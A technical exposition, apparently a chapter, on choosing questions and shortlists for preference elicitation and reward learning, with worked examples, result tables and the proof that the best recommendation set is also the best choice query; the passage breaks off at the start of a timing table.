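A belief that is uniform from 0.667 to 1 has the same entropy as one that is uniform from 0.3 to 0.633, since both ranges are a third as wide as the original. Under the first, the agent recommends x4 and the expected regret is zero. The second spans the boundary between x1 and x2, and even the best recommendation has an expected regret of 0.043. Uncertainty about w can cause regret only when it leaves open which region w lies in.

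It may not matter much to her, because two items are almost equally good near the boundary between their regions. If she is content with any item within 0.07 of the best, the regions widen and overlap. Item x1 is then good enough for w from 0 to 0.534 and x4 from 0.459 to 1, so together they cover the whole range. Asking her to compare x1 with x2 is now enough to find an acceptable item, whatever she answers. Finding the best item takes two questions, and narrowing w to a range of 0.01 would take at least seven yes-or-no questions.

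Sometimes a whole dimension of uncertainty has no effect on which decision is best. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) covers decisions that maximise or minimise a linear function whose coefficients the agent must predict. Doubling every coefficient doesn't change the best decision, so the method focuses on the direction of the predicted coefficient vector and ignores its scale.

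### Cutting the links between regions

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, turned this idea into a general algorithm called Hyperedge Cutting. They start with a set of hypotheses about the user, a set of questions, and decision regions that may overlap. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before some region contains every remaining hypothesis.

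1. Put hypotheses that belong to exactly the same regions into one group.
2. Draw a link (a hyperedge) through every combination of k groups that no single region contains. A combination may include the same group more than once.
3. Weight each link by the product of its groups' probabilities.
4. Ask the question whose answer is expected to remove the most weight by ruling out hypotheses.
5. Stop when there are no links left.

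Javdani and colleagues prove that, if k is large enough, the last link disappears exactly when one region contains all the remaining hypotheses. The more the regions overlap, the larger k has to be. If they don't overlap, k is 2 and each link joins two different regions.

For the five items with exact regions, the links start with a total weight of 0.366. Comparing x1 with x2 reduces this to 0.059 on average, and comparing x1 with x4 reduces it to 0.062. The algorithm therefore begins with x1 and x2, although information gain and EVOI are both higher for x1 and x4. Comparing x1 with x4 splits the range at 0.511, inside x2's region, so x2 could be the best item after either answer. Comparing x1 with x2 splits the range at a boundary, and one more question always identifies the region, for a total of two. An agent that starts with x1 and x4 needs 2.34 questions on average, even if it chooses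 the rest optimally. If it could ask only one question, x1 and x4 would be slightly better, with an EVOI of 0.124 against 0.122.

The algorithm is guaranteed to ask, on average, at most (k · ln(1/p) + 1) times as many questions as the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This bound is loose, since the factor is about 23 for 1,682 equally likely films and k = 3.

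In practice, Hyperedge Cutting did much better than that suggests. Javdani and colleagues tested it on 1,682 films, using clusters of similar films as the decision regions. A simulated user had one film in mind and said which of two others was closer to it. With eight clusters and each film in two of them, Hyperedge Cutting took 6.7 questions on average to find a suitable cluster, while one-step EVOI took 10.3. A version that tried to identify the exact film, but could stop as soon as one cluster contained all the remaining candidates, took 8.5.

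The comparison put EVOI at some disadvantage because it counted questions until the agent was certain, whereas one-step EVOI chooses each question as if the agent had to decide right after it. The two methods did equally well in a second test, in which a robot searched for a button by touch and usually needed two or three touches.

The algorithm also assumes noiseless answers, so one mistaken answer permanently rules out the truth. Computation time grows quickly with overlap. Choosing questions took 0.026 seconds with k = 2, but up to two minutes with k = 5.

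### Asking about the most costly confusion

Hyperedge Cutting accounts for how probable the regions are, but not for how much the user would lose if the agent confused them. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) focus on that loss in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. They study reward learning, in which a robot learns a reward function, its version of a utility function, from a person's feedback. The person compares two paths the robot could take, and the robot learns how she weighs features such as speed and distance from other cars. Many different weights lead to the same best path, so the robot can waste questions telling them apart.

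Their method runs as follows.

1. Draw a sample of possible weights and find the best path for each.
2. For every pair of weights w and w′, work out how bad the best path for w would be for a user with w′, and the reverse. Add the two regrets and multiply the sum by the probabilities of w and w′.
3. Show the user the two paths from the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the belief and repeat.
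5. After the last question, take the path that is best for the average weights.

Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs, but the rule also works with differences. In the five-item example, confusing w = 0 with w = 1 causes the most regret. Giving x3 to a user with w = 1 loses 1, and giving x4 to a user with w = 0 loses 0.75, so the agent asks about x3 and x4. This is a good question, with an EVOI of 0.119 compared with 0.124 for the best available. But the rule takes 2.57 questions on average to get the belief into one region, compared with 2 for Hyperedge Cutting, because it asks about the extremes before the boundaries. Once only one region is left, every pair of w values has the same best item, so every score is zero.

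Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain in three simulated tasks. They measured how far the learned weights pointed away from the true ones (the weight error) and how much worse the learned path was than the user's best path (the path error).

In a driving task with four features, information gain recovered the weights more accurately than the maximum-regret rule, but the two methods' paths were about equally good. With extra features, information gain still had a median path error of about 0.05 after ten questions, while the maximum-regret rule had come close to zero after eight. The difference was clearest in a task where a robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user might want it to enter or avoid. Both methods recovered the weights equally badly, but the maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information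 gain still had a mean path error of about 0.15 after eight.

The rule requires a way to find the best behaviour for any given reward function, which is trivial with five items but may be very hard for a robot with many joints.

### Learning the difference between two plans

Maximum regret also allows only one kind of question, in which the user compares two complete behaviours. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total reward, called its return.

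In their example, a robot collects food for someone and can ask her to rate each kind. It can take only four steps. Two policies could be the best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, whereas learning the whole reward function would require ratings for all four foods.

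The method chooses a question in two steps. Write G(π) for the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is.

1. From a set of candidate policies, pick the two for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) has the highest entropy.
2. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

In the food example, the difference is the apple's rating minus the corn's. If each rating has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. Learning the apple's exact rating reduces this to 1, while learning the cherry's leaves it at 2.

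Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to ask for information about which policy is best, though doing so might seem more natural. The agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and it would use questions to distinguish policies with almost the same return.

Their own criterion has a weakness too. When beliefs are normal, the entropy of the difference depends only on its variance, so it does not show whether one policy is already far ahead. The choice of candidates partly makes up for this. The program repeatedly draws a reward function from the belief and adds the best policy for that function to the list of candidates. A policy that is clearly behind will rarely be the best for any draw, so it is unlikely to become a candidate.

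The method did very well in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Information-directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
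| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |

Choosing questions to maximize information gain about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The information-directed method first asked about places near the start, where the robot still was, and asked about places farther along as the robot learned to move. It found much better policies, though the reward function it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall.

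With frequent updates, the method took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. On eight standard movement tasks with a neural network as the reward model, it learned faster on average, but on a few of them it did worse than asking random questions.

### Choosing what counts as the same

The methods so far all aim at the best behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose the aim of the acquisition function, the score an agent uses to pick its next question. The designer supplies an alignment measure f(w, w′), which is high when the reward functions with parameters w and w′ are alike in whatever way matters for the application, such as ranking behaviours in the same order.

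Ideally, the agent would maximise the alignment between what it learns and the user's true reward function. It doesn't know that function, so Ellis and colleagues replace it with a reward function drawn from the agent's belief. The agent asks the question that will, on average, make two independent draws from its updated belief most closely aligned.

Computed directly, this would require a new sample from the updated belief for every possible question and answer. Bayes' rule avoids that. The quantity to maximise is the sum over responses of P(r) times the average of f under P_r. Each updated probability equals P(w) · P(r | q, w) / P(r). Substituting this for both w and w′ puts P(r)² in the denominator, and the P(r) in front cancels one factor. What remains is

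score(q) = Σ E[P(r | q, w) · P(r | q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(r),

where the sum runs over the responses and E is the average over pairs drawn from the current belief. One sample now serves for every question.

For example, let f be 0 if w and w′ lie in the same decision region and −1 if they don't. Take the earlier belief in which w is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The best items for these values are x1 and x4, so two draws have different best items half the time and the average of f is −0.5. The formula gives the question about x1 and x2 a score of −0.087, which means that after the answer, two draws would have different best items only about 9% of the time.

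Information gain is a special case. Set f(w, w′) = log₂ P(w | r), the logarithm of the updated belief, which does not involve w′. The average of P(r | q, w′) over w′ is P(r), and it cancels the denominator:

score(q) = Σ E[P(r | q, w) · log₂ P(w | r)] = −Σ P(r) H(P_r).

This is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the question is the same for every question, so the question with the highest score also has the highest information gain. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the proof departs slightly from the original setup, because f now depends on the answers as well as on the two reward functions.

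The formula also covers EVOI if we take the same liberty. Let x_r be the best item after response r, and set f(w, w′) = u(x_r; w). The same cancellation leaves the expected posterior utility, Σ P(r) EU*(P_r). Choosing between information gain and EVOI therefore means choosing f.

### Testing transfer to a new domain

Ellis and colleagues tested three alignment measures. Log-likelihood is high when two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. ρ-projection compares how strongly two reward functions favour each of a list of behaviours. EPIC is a distance between reward functions that ignores certain differences that can't affect the best policy.

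In every task, the agent asked questions in one domain and the researchers judged the learned reward function in another. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection measures used behaviours from the second domain, so the agent could choose questions to suit that domain.

| Task | Domain of the questions | Domain of the test | What the agent had to learn | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 normally distributed features | 10 of the 15 features now always close to −1 or 1 | 15 weights | 50 |
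| Feeding a patient | A Sawyer robot arm | A Jaco robot arm | Where the spoon should go | 100 |
| Quality of writing | Reddit comments about pets' health | Reddit comments about philosophy | Weights for sentiment, readability and relevance | 50 |

In the synthetic task, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both beat information gain on both measures, and each was the best on its own measure. In the feeding task, all three versions beat information gain on all three measures. In the language task, both of the versions tested beat information gain, but the log-likelihood version ended up ahead even on the ρ-projection measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing questions one at a time caused this, since the ρ-projection version had been ahead early on. They report improvements of up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

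Ellis and colleagues simulated all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward function. In the language task they also drew the "views on writing quality" at random, so the result is weak evidence of how real readers' tastes carry over from one forum to another. The new method had both a better-aimed criterion and examples from the test domain, which ordinary information gain cannot use, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two advantages. A version of information gain aimed at answers in the test domain would have been a stronger baseline.

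### Changing the belief instead of the criterion

An agent can also keep using information gain but apply it to a different belief. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) did this for robots that have already watched a person demonstrate a task. People can't attend to everything at once, so someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person.

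Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features the demonstrations neglected, then rebuild the starting belief accordingly. They keep what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, make the belief flat for the neglected ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by ordinary information gain asks about those. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. It also improved the learned rewards in a user study, and more so when the robot told users which features to look at.

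This approach directs questions to what the demonstrations didn't cover, which may not be what the decision depends on. A robot could be very unsure about a feature missing from the demonstrations, even if that feature would make no difference to its path.

Other recent work chooses what data to collect based on the decision the data will inform. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) shows how to derive a data-collection criterion from any loss function, and its method reduced test losses relative to existing techniques. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) found that many more experiments are nearly optimal for a given decision than one would expect from information gain. For preference elicitation, this would mean that an agent can often choose an easier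 question and still make an almost equally good recommendation.

### When the later decision is unknown

All these savings depend on knowing the decision. Suppose the agent has learned that w is at least 0.667 and has stopped asking. If x4 then sells out, the agent can recommend x2 without asking again, because x2 is the next best item throughout the range. But if a new laptop arrives with features 0.9 and 0.5, it beats x4 when w is below 0.833 and loses to it above. The expected regret of the best recommendation rises from 0 to 0.025, and the agent has to ask again, which it would not have to do if it had learned w exactly.

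*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines an application as a set of possible outputs and a loss for each output under each reward function. Feedback narrows down the reward functions that are still possible, and the agent picks the output with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the application. If the feedback shows only that w is between 0.667 and 1, the measure is zero for recommending one of the five items. For reporting w, it is 0.167, because the safest report is 0.833 and w could be at either end of the range. When the application is unknown, the framework lets the agent treat learning the reward function as the goal.

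Later decisions can change which question is best to ask. For one dinner, asking the guest about her allergy is worth 0.18 and asking about her preferred cuisine is worth 0.05. Suppose she will also come to three later dinners where none of the dishes contain nuts. The allergy question is worth nothing for those dinners, while the cuisine question is worth another 0.05 for each. The cuisine question is then the better one to ask, because it is worth 0.20 over all four dinners and the allergy question is worth 0.18.

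Lindner and colleagues warn that their targeted method may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalises, because it is designed to find a good policy for one environment. They suggest aiming for good policies across a range of environments. *CRED* (2026) still chooses questions by information gain about the reward weights, but it also varies the environment in which the user compares behaviours so that her answers reveal more about those weights.

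However, accurate weights do not guarantee good behaviour in other scenarios. Wilde and colleagues generated thousands of imperfect estimates of users' weights and tested whether the path error or the weight error in one driving scenario better predicted the path error in others. The correlation was 0.92 for the path error and 0.28 for the weight error. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the building with 18 areas, neither error predicted the path error on other routes, because the robot learns little from one route about areas off that route. It has to ask about those areas if it may need to cross them later.

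*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) compares targeted and broad learning more directly. Its program trains one neural network to choose measurements and another to make the final estimate, both to minimize the same loss. In one task, the program applied forces to a simulated pendulum to estimate the pendulum's physical properties. The table shows the errors in thousandths. The weighted error counts some properties more than others.

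| Measurements chosen for | Estimates trained for | Plain error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Plain error | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Weighted error | Weighted error | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Information gain | Plain error | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Information gain | Weighted error | 7.3 | 4.4 |

Measurements chosen to reduce the weighted error brought it down to 3.5, compared with 4.4 for measurements chosen for information gain. If the plain error mattered instead, the targeted measurements did worse (9.8 against 7.3). But when the purpose changed from plain to weighted error, information gain had no advantage (5.0 against 4.9). On a harder task with a double pendulum, targeted measurements gave lower plain and weighted errors than information gain did, whichever error they were chosen to reduce. Learning broadly therefore helps with some changes of purpose, but not all.

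Often the agent has only partial knowledge of the later decision. It can then average over the decisions it considers plausible. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* tested this with 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and 24 noisy measurements to share among them. Two decision makers would use the results, each with a different rule for choosing and a partly different list of candidates. Measurements planned for one decision maker neglected candidates that only the other could choose. Planning for the average of the two gave a lower average loss than planning for either alone, and the advantage was largest when their lists had little in common.

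The same paper gives an example of an agent targeting the wrong decision. A manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. When the manufacturer inspected only until its own judgement was settled, the customer accepted fewer than 1% of batches and the average loss was 0.648. Inspecting at random until the budget ran out gave a loss of 0.524, and maximising information gain gave 0.432. Planning for the customer's actual rule reduced the loss to 0.265.

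A targeted agent may also know the decision but have the wrong model of the answers. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar (2026) found that decision-aware methods can quickly become confident in a choice that hidden influences on the data would overturn. Harikumar still targets the decision, but chooses data that keep it stable under the worst plausible influences.

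## When the best shortlist is also the best question

Customers of an online shop can buy any product it shows them. CritiqueShop, a shopping tool, displays a recommended product and, below it, several alternatives that are better in some respects and worse in others. A customer who clicks on an alternative may be about to buy it, or she may only be telling the program what to show her next.

A shortlist in such a shop should contain something the customer will like, and her pick should also teach the program a lot about her taste. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if she chooses without error, the best shortlist of a given size is also a best single question of that size. The two aims can seem to conflict because the products that look best so far may all be alike, so that her choice among them reveals little. They published the theorem for expected utility in 2010, in *Optimal Bayesian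 Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, a year after a version for minimax regret.

### Two values for one shortlist

Let S be a shortlist of k items. Write P(x) for the probability that the user picks item x from it, and P_x for the agent's belief after she has done so. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the value of the shortlist to a user who keeps what she picks:

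EUS(S) = Σ P(x) · EU(x; P_x),

where the sum runs over the items in S. If she never makes a mistake, she always takes the best item on the list, and the formula becomes

EUS(S) = Σ P(w) · max over x in S of u(x; w).

*Optimal Recommendation Sets* (Price and Messinger, 2005) had already proposed choosing shortlists by this second formula. The agent leaves some of its uncertainty for the user to resolve, since she knows her own taste.

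As a question, the same shortlist is worth its expected posterior utility (EPU). With her pick as the answer, the earlier formula becomes

EPU(S) = Σ P(x) · EU*(P_x).

Each pick has the same weight in one sum as in the other. The sums differ only in what the user ends up with, which is the item she picked in EUS(S) and the best item in the catalogue given her pick in EPU(S). Since the item she picked is also in the catalogue, the agent can always recommend it, so EPU(S) is never below EUS(S).

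The gap can be large. The table shows both calculations for x3 and x5 in the five-item example, with the uniform belief and noiseless answers.

| Her pick | Probability | Expected utility of her pick | Best recommendation afterwards | Expected utility of that recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.474 | 0.572 | x1 | 0.602 |
| x5 | 0.526 | 0.447 | x4 | 0.737 |
| Average | | 0.507 (EUS) | | 0.673 (EPU) |

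Most of the gap comes from the users who pick x5. They like x5 only in comparison with x3, and the agent can infer from their pick that they would probably much prefer x4.

The next table gives both values for all ten pairs, with the best questions at the top.

| Pair | EPU (as a question) | EUS (as a shortlist) | Items the agent might recommend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0.674 | x1, x4 |
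| x3, x5 | 0.673 | 0.507 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x2 | 0.672 | 0.662 | x1, x4 |
| x3, x4 | 0.669 | 0.661 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x3 | 0.662 | 0.654 | x1, x4 |
| x4, x5 | 0.661 | 0.556 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x4 | 0.658 | 0.567 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x5 | 0.646 | 0.536 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x5 | 0.631 | 0.560 | x2, x3 |
| x1, x3 | 0.622 | 0.521 | x2, x3 |

The pair x1 and x4 is both the best shortlist and the best question, with a value of 0.674 in each case. Below the top row, the two rankings have little in common. For example, the second-best question, x3 and x5, is the worst shortlist.

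The values of the questions are also much closer together than those of the shortlists. Choosing the worst question instead of the best lowers the value by 0.052, while choosing the worst shortlist lowers it by 0.167. An agent that considered only EPU and accepted a nearly optimal pair could easily show the user x3 and x5.

### The proof

The proof depends on a method, which Viappiani and Boutilier call T, for improving a shortlist. T replaces each item with the one the agent would recommend if the user picked the original. For example, T replaces x3 and x5 with x1 and x4.

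1. Take any set S of k items, to use as a question. For each item xᵢ in S, let yᵢ be the best recommendation after the user picks xᵢ. The items yᵢ make up T(S).
2. Suppose the agent asks about S and then makes its recommendation. A user who picks xᵢ receives yᵢ. EPU(S) is the average utility that users get in this way.
3. Now suppose the agent offers T(S) as a shortlist instead. The same user can still have yᵢ, because it is on the list, but she can also take another item from the list if she likes it better. She does at least as well as before, whatever her w.
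4. Since this holds for every w, it holds on average, so EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).
5. Let S* be the shortlist of size k with the highest EUS. Then, for any S of size k,

EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*) ≥ EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).

So no question of size k is better than S*. If we replace S with S*, the chain begins and ends with the same number, so EUS(S*) must equal EPU(S*). That is why the two values in the top row of the table are the same.

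The agent may recommend the same item after two different picks, in which case T(S) has fewer than k items. It can then add any items to bring the number up to k, because extra options never make a user who chooses without error worse off.

The five items show where the gain in step 3 comes from. If the agent asks a user with w = 0.5 about x3 and x5, she picks x5, and the agent recommends x4, which is worth 0.5 to her. She would have preferred x1, which is worth 0.515. If the agent offers her x1 and x4 directly, she takes x1. Only users with w between 0.474 and 0.511 benefit this way, so average utility rises only from 0.673 to 0.674.

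An agent that asks a question and then recommends one of k items is in effect guessing which of the k the user would choose, so it can't do better than letting her choose.

The proof also explains why 0.511 was the best place to split the range of w. At w = 0.511, x1 and x4, the two items the agent would recommend, are equally good, so asking the user to compare them splits the range there.

### Her pick is the recommendation

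Because EUS and EPU are equal for S*, the agent can't improve on the user's pick from it. If she picks x4 from the pair x1 and x4, the agent would also recommend x4 after hearing her answer. This is useful to a shop that doesn't know whether she will take her pick home or ask for the agent's advice first. With a weaker pair such as x1 and x2, the agent may have reason to override her choice, as it did earlier when she picked x2.

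Viappiani and Boutilier use this property to solve the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and asks whether she wants to switch to the other closed door.

In their version, the host is the user, the contestant is the agent, and a door is worth 1 if it hides the car and 0 otherwise. By picking door 1, the contestant in effect asks the host which of doors 2 and 3 is better, and the host answers by leaving that door closed. (If both hide goats, he chooses at random.) Doors 2 and 3 together hide the car with probability 2/3. No other pair does better, so they are an optimal shortlist, and the best recommendation is the door the host leaves closed. The contestant should switch to that door, which wins two times out of three.

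### What the theorem covers

By the theorem, the best shortlist of each size is always a best question of that size, but a best question may be a bad shortlist. If the EUS of a shortlist is within 0.01 of the maximum, its EPU is too, because EPU is at least as high as EUS and the two maxima are equal. But a question whose EPU is within 0.01 of the maximum, such as x3 and x5, can have an EUS 0.167 below that of the best shortlist. An agent that has to search for a set under time pressure should therefore search by EUS, even if the user cannot take anything from the list.

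The result also assumes that the user wants one item. Someone choosing songs for a playlist or dinners for a week cares how the items go together, so the value of a set is no longer just the value of its best item. Viappiani and Boutilier leave that problem to other models.

EPU accounts for only the next question, so the theorem does not show that the best shortlist is the best first question in a longer interview. The theorem also does not fully carry over to users who make mistakes, because under the logistic model the best shortlist and the best question can be different sets.

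Finally, EUS and EPU are both averages over the agent's belief, so a shortlist can be optimal on both counts and still disappoint the user if that belief is badly wrong. The theorem rules out a conflict between the two aims, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent achieves either.

### Questions of other kinds

So far the agent has only asked which item on a list the user likes most. It could also ask whether she cares about battery life, or how much she wants to spend. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, proved that no question with k possible answers has a higher EVOI than the best choice from k items, so an agent with a single question gains nothing from these other kinds of question. The proof is nearly the same as before, since step 3 works for any question that leads the agent to one of k recommendations.

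For example, asking the dinner guest about her allergy had an EPU of 0.93. The agent could instead offer her a Thai dish with nuts and the same dish without. She takes the nut-free version only if she is allergic, so her choice gives the same information as her answer would. The EUS of this shortlist is also 0.93, and by Cohn's result no other yes-or-no question can do better. The agent can therefore offer the two dishes without asking about the allergy first, as long as she reads the descriptions carefully.

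The argument also applies to questions about imaginary items. If a shop asks customers to compare two laptops that don't exist, each designed to bring out a particular trade-off, T replaces them with real laptops without making the question less useful. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice, because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

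*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) showed that the result can fail when an agent plans several questions together.

Sometimes the agent cannot ask its ideal question. A housing assistant might have only a fixed list of questions about neighbourhoods and parking. Cohn's solution, wishful query projection, first finds the best shortlist as if the agent could ask anything. One version then picks the permitted question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about what the user would have chosen from that shortlist. This version still maximises expected information gain, but about a choice that matters to the decision.

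Suppose a shop can order x4 but has none to display. The ideal question compares x1 with x4. Among the pairs without x4, the choice between x3 and x5 reveals the most about how the customer would have answered the ideal question, and it also has the highest EPU. Cohn found that choosing questions this way came close to the best EVOI available when the permitted questions covered a balanced range and included some valuable ones.

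### The worst-case version

The same theorem holds for an agent that has no probabilities and goes by minimax regret. The setwise maximum regret of a shortlist is the most that a user could lose by having to choose from it:

SMR(S; W) = max over w in W of [max over y of u(y; w) − max over x in S of u(x; w)],

where y ranges over the whole catalogue. To score the same set as a question, the agent works out the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer and takes the largest. Viappiani and Boutilier call this the worst-case regret, WR(S; W).

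Lower values are now better, so the inequalities reverse. WR(S) is never above SMR(S). If T replaces each item in S with the minimax regret choice after the user picks that item, then SMR(T(S)) is never above WR(S). So, as before, the shortlist with the smallest SMR also has the smallest WR.

In the five-item example, x1 and x4 are again the best pair, with 0.07 on both measures. Two other pairs are equally good questions but worse shortlists, with an SMR of 0.10 for x1 and x2 and 0.50 for x3 and x5.

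The minimax choice for a single recommendation, x5, does badly on a shortlist, where every pair that includes it has an SMR of at least 0.45. A shortlisted item is useful only to users who prefer it to everything else on the list, and x5 is never anyone's favourite. Both x1 and x4 are risky alone, but each is good where the other is bad.

### Why the top items make a poor shortlist

Many recommenders show the k items with the highest individual scores. Viappiani and Boutilier work through an example by Price and Messinger of how this can go wrong. The example has four laptops, rated on battery life and processor speed.

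| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Half of the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the other half are business travellers who care only about battery life. Laptops B and C are compromises, and they have the highest expected utility. But a customer who can choose between two laptops has less need for a compromise.

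| Shortlist | Utility to an editor | Utility to a traveller | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B and D | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A and D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best shortlist contains the two laptops with the lowest individual scores, and the worst contains the two with the highest. Ranking items one by one can't identify the best shortlist, because an item's value depends on the other items on the list. Once B is on the list, C adds only 0.05, because it suits travellers only slightly better than B does.

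All six pairs are perfect as questions. The customer's answer to any of them reveals whether they are an editor or a traveller, and the agent then recommends A or D, so the EPU is always 1. A shop that showed B and C would learn everything it needed but still lose 0.40 on average if customers bought from the first page.

Viappiani and Boutilier also add a third, equally common type of customer, who gives battery life a weight of 0.52 and speed 0.48. One choice between two laptops is no longer enough to identify a customer's type for certain. A and D are still the best pair both as a shortlist and as a question, at 0.848. B and C tie with them as a question but are worth only 0.584 as a shortlist.

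Showing the top k items sometimes works fairly well. In the five-item example, it gives x1 and x2, whose EUS is only 0.012 below the maximum. It would be the right method for customers who picked from the list at random, because the value of a list would be the average of the individual scores. The method does badly when the top items are close substitutes and customers know what they want.

Choosing items by their individual scores can also produce weak questions. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users choosing among 187 student rentals, with an agent showing three at a time. For the first 35 rounds, showing the three with the smallest individual maximum regrets reduced minimax regret no faster than showing three at random. Minimax regret took about 50 rounds to reach zero, compared with about 35 for methods that considered the three rentals as a set. In the Bayesian version, showing the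 top three did poorly at first but gradually caught up.

### Finding a good shortlist quickly

The theorem saves computing time even when the user can't take anything from the list, because searching for the set with the highest EUS also finds a best question. EUS is faster to compute because it depends only on the items in the set, whereas EPU requires a search of the whole catalogue. With n items in the catalogue and m samples from the belief, checking every set of size k takes time proportional to nᵏ⁺¹ · k · m for EPU and nᵏ · k · m for EUS.

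Checking every set is still slow. Price and Messinger proved that finding the best shortlist is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly when k can grow. *Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) studies the related problem of choosing k uncertain quantities so that the highest is as large as possible on average. This problem comes up in auctions and search engines, where a system may be able to explore only a few candidates.

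**Greedy selection** builds the shortlist one item at a time, always adding the item that raises EUS the most. In the five-item example, it starts with x2, the best item alone, and then adds x1, for an EUS of 0.662, which is 98% of the maximum. It can't reach the best pair, x1 and x4, because it can't remove x2 from the list.

The method works because EUS has diminishing returns (submodularity). Adding an item to a list never raises EUS more than adding it to part of that list would. For the five items, the best lists of one, two, three and four items have EUS values of 0.550, 0.674, 0.680 and 0.684.

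If utilities are never negative, this leads to a guarantee. Suppose the best pair, a and b, has an EUS of V.

1. The expected utilities of a and b must add up to at least V, so one of them is worth at least V/2 alone. The greedy method starts with the best single item, whose value G is therefore also at least V/2.
2. If the agent added both a and b to this item, the list would be worth at least V. By diminishing returns, adding just one of them must close at least half of the gap V − G.
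3. The greedy pair is therefore worth at least G + (V − G)/2, which is at least 75% of V.

For lists of k items, the same reasoning guarantees at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the maximum, which is 70% for three items and falls towards 63% as k grows. The guarantee also holds for EPU, because a set's EPU is at least its EUS and the two maxima are equal.

These percentages are weak guarantees. In the five-item example, 75% of the maximum is 0.505, and even the worst pair has an EUS of 0.507. Recommending x2 alone would also meet that threshold, although the agent would learn nothing from it. The percentage also depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every utility would bring every pair above 98% without changing anyone's preferences. Better evidence for greedy selection comes from simulations with the student rentals and noiseless answers, in which greedily chosen pairs reduced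 regret almost as fast as exactly optimal ones.

A shortcut called lazy evaluation makes the method faster. The gain from adding an item can only shrink as the list grows, so an item's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. If that limit is below the best gain found so far in this round, the program does not need to recalculate the item's gain.

**Query iteration** uses T directly. The agent starts with any set, replaces each item with the best recommendation after that pick, and repeats this until EUS stops rising. Starting from x1 and x3, it goes through these steps:

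| Step | Pair | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x1, x3 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| After one round | x2, x3 | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| After two rounds | x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

Each pair's EUS is at least as high as the EPU of the pair before it, as step 4 of the proof requires. In the laptop example, query iteration goes from the worst shortlist, B and C, to the best one in a single round.

Query iteration gets stuck if the agent would recommend the same item whatever the user picked, because T then shrinks the set to that one item and leaves no question to ask. To avoid this, Viappiani and Boutilier build the starting set from the best single item. They then draw possible users from the belief and add each one's favourite if she likes it better than everything already in the set. This resembles the simple rule that did best with films in Vendrov and colleagues' experiments, which was to ask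 about the favourites of two sampled users.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, give the time each method needs to find one set.

| Catalogue | Exact search by EPU | Exact search by EUS | Greedy selection | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
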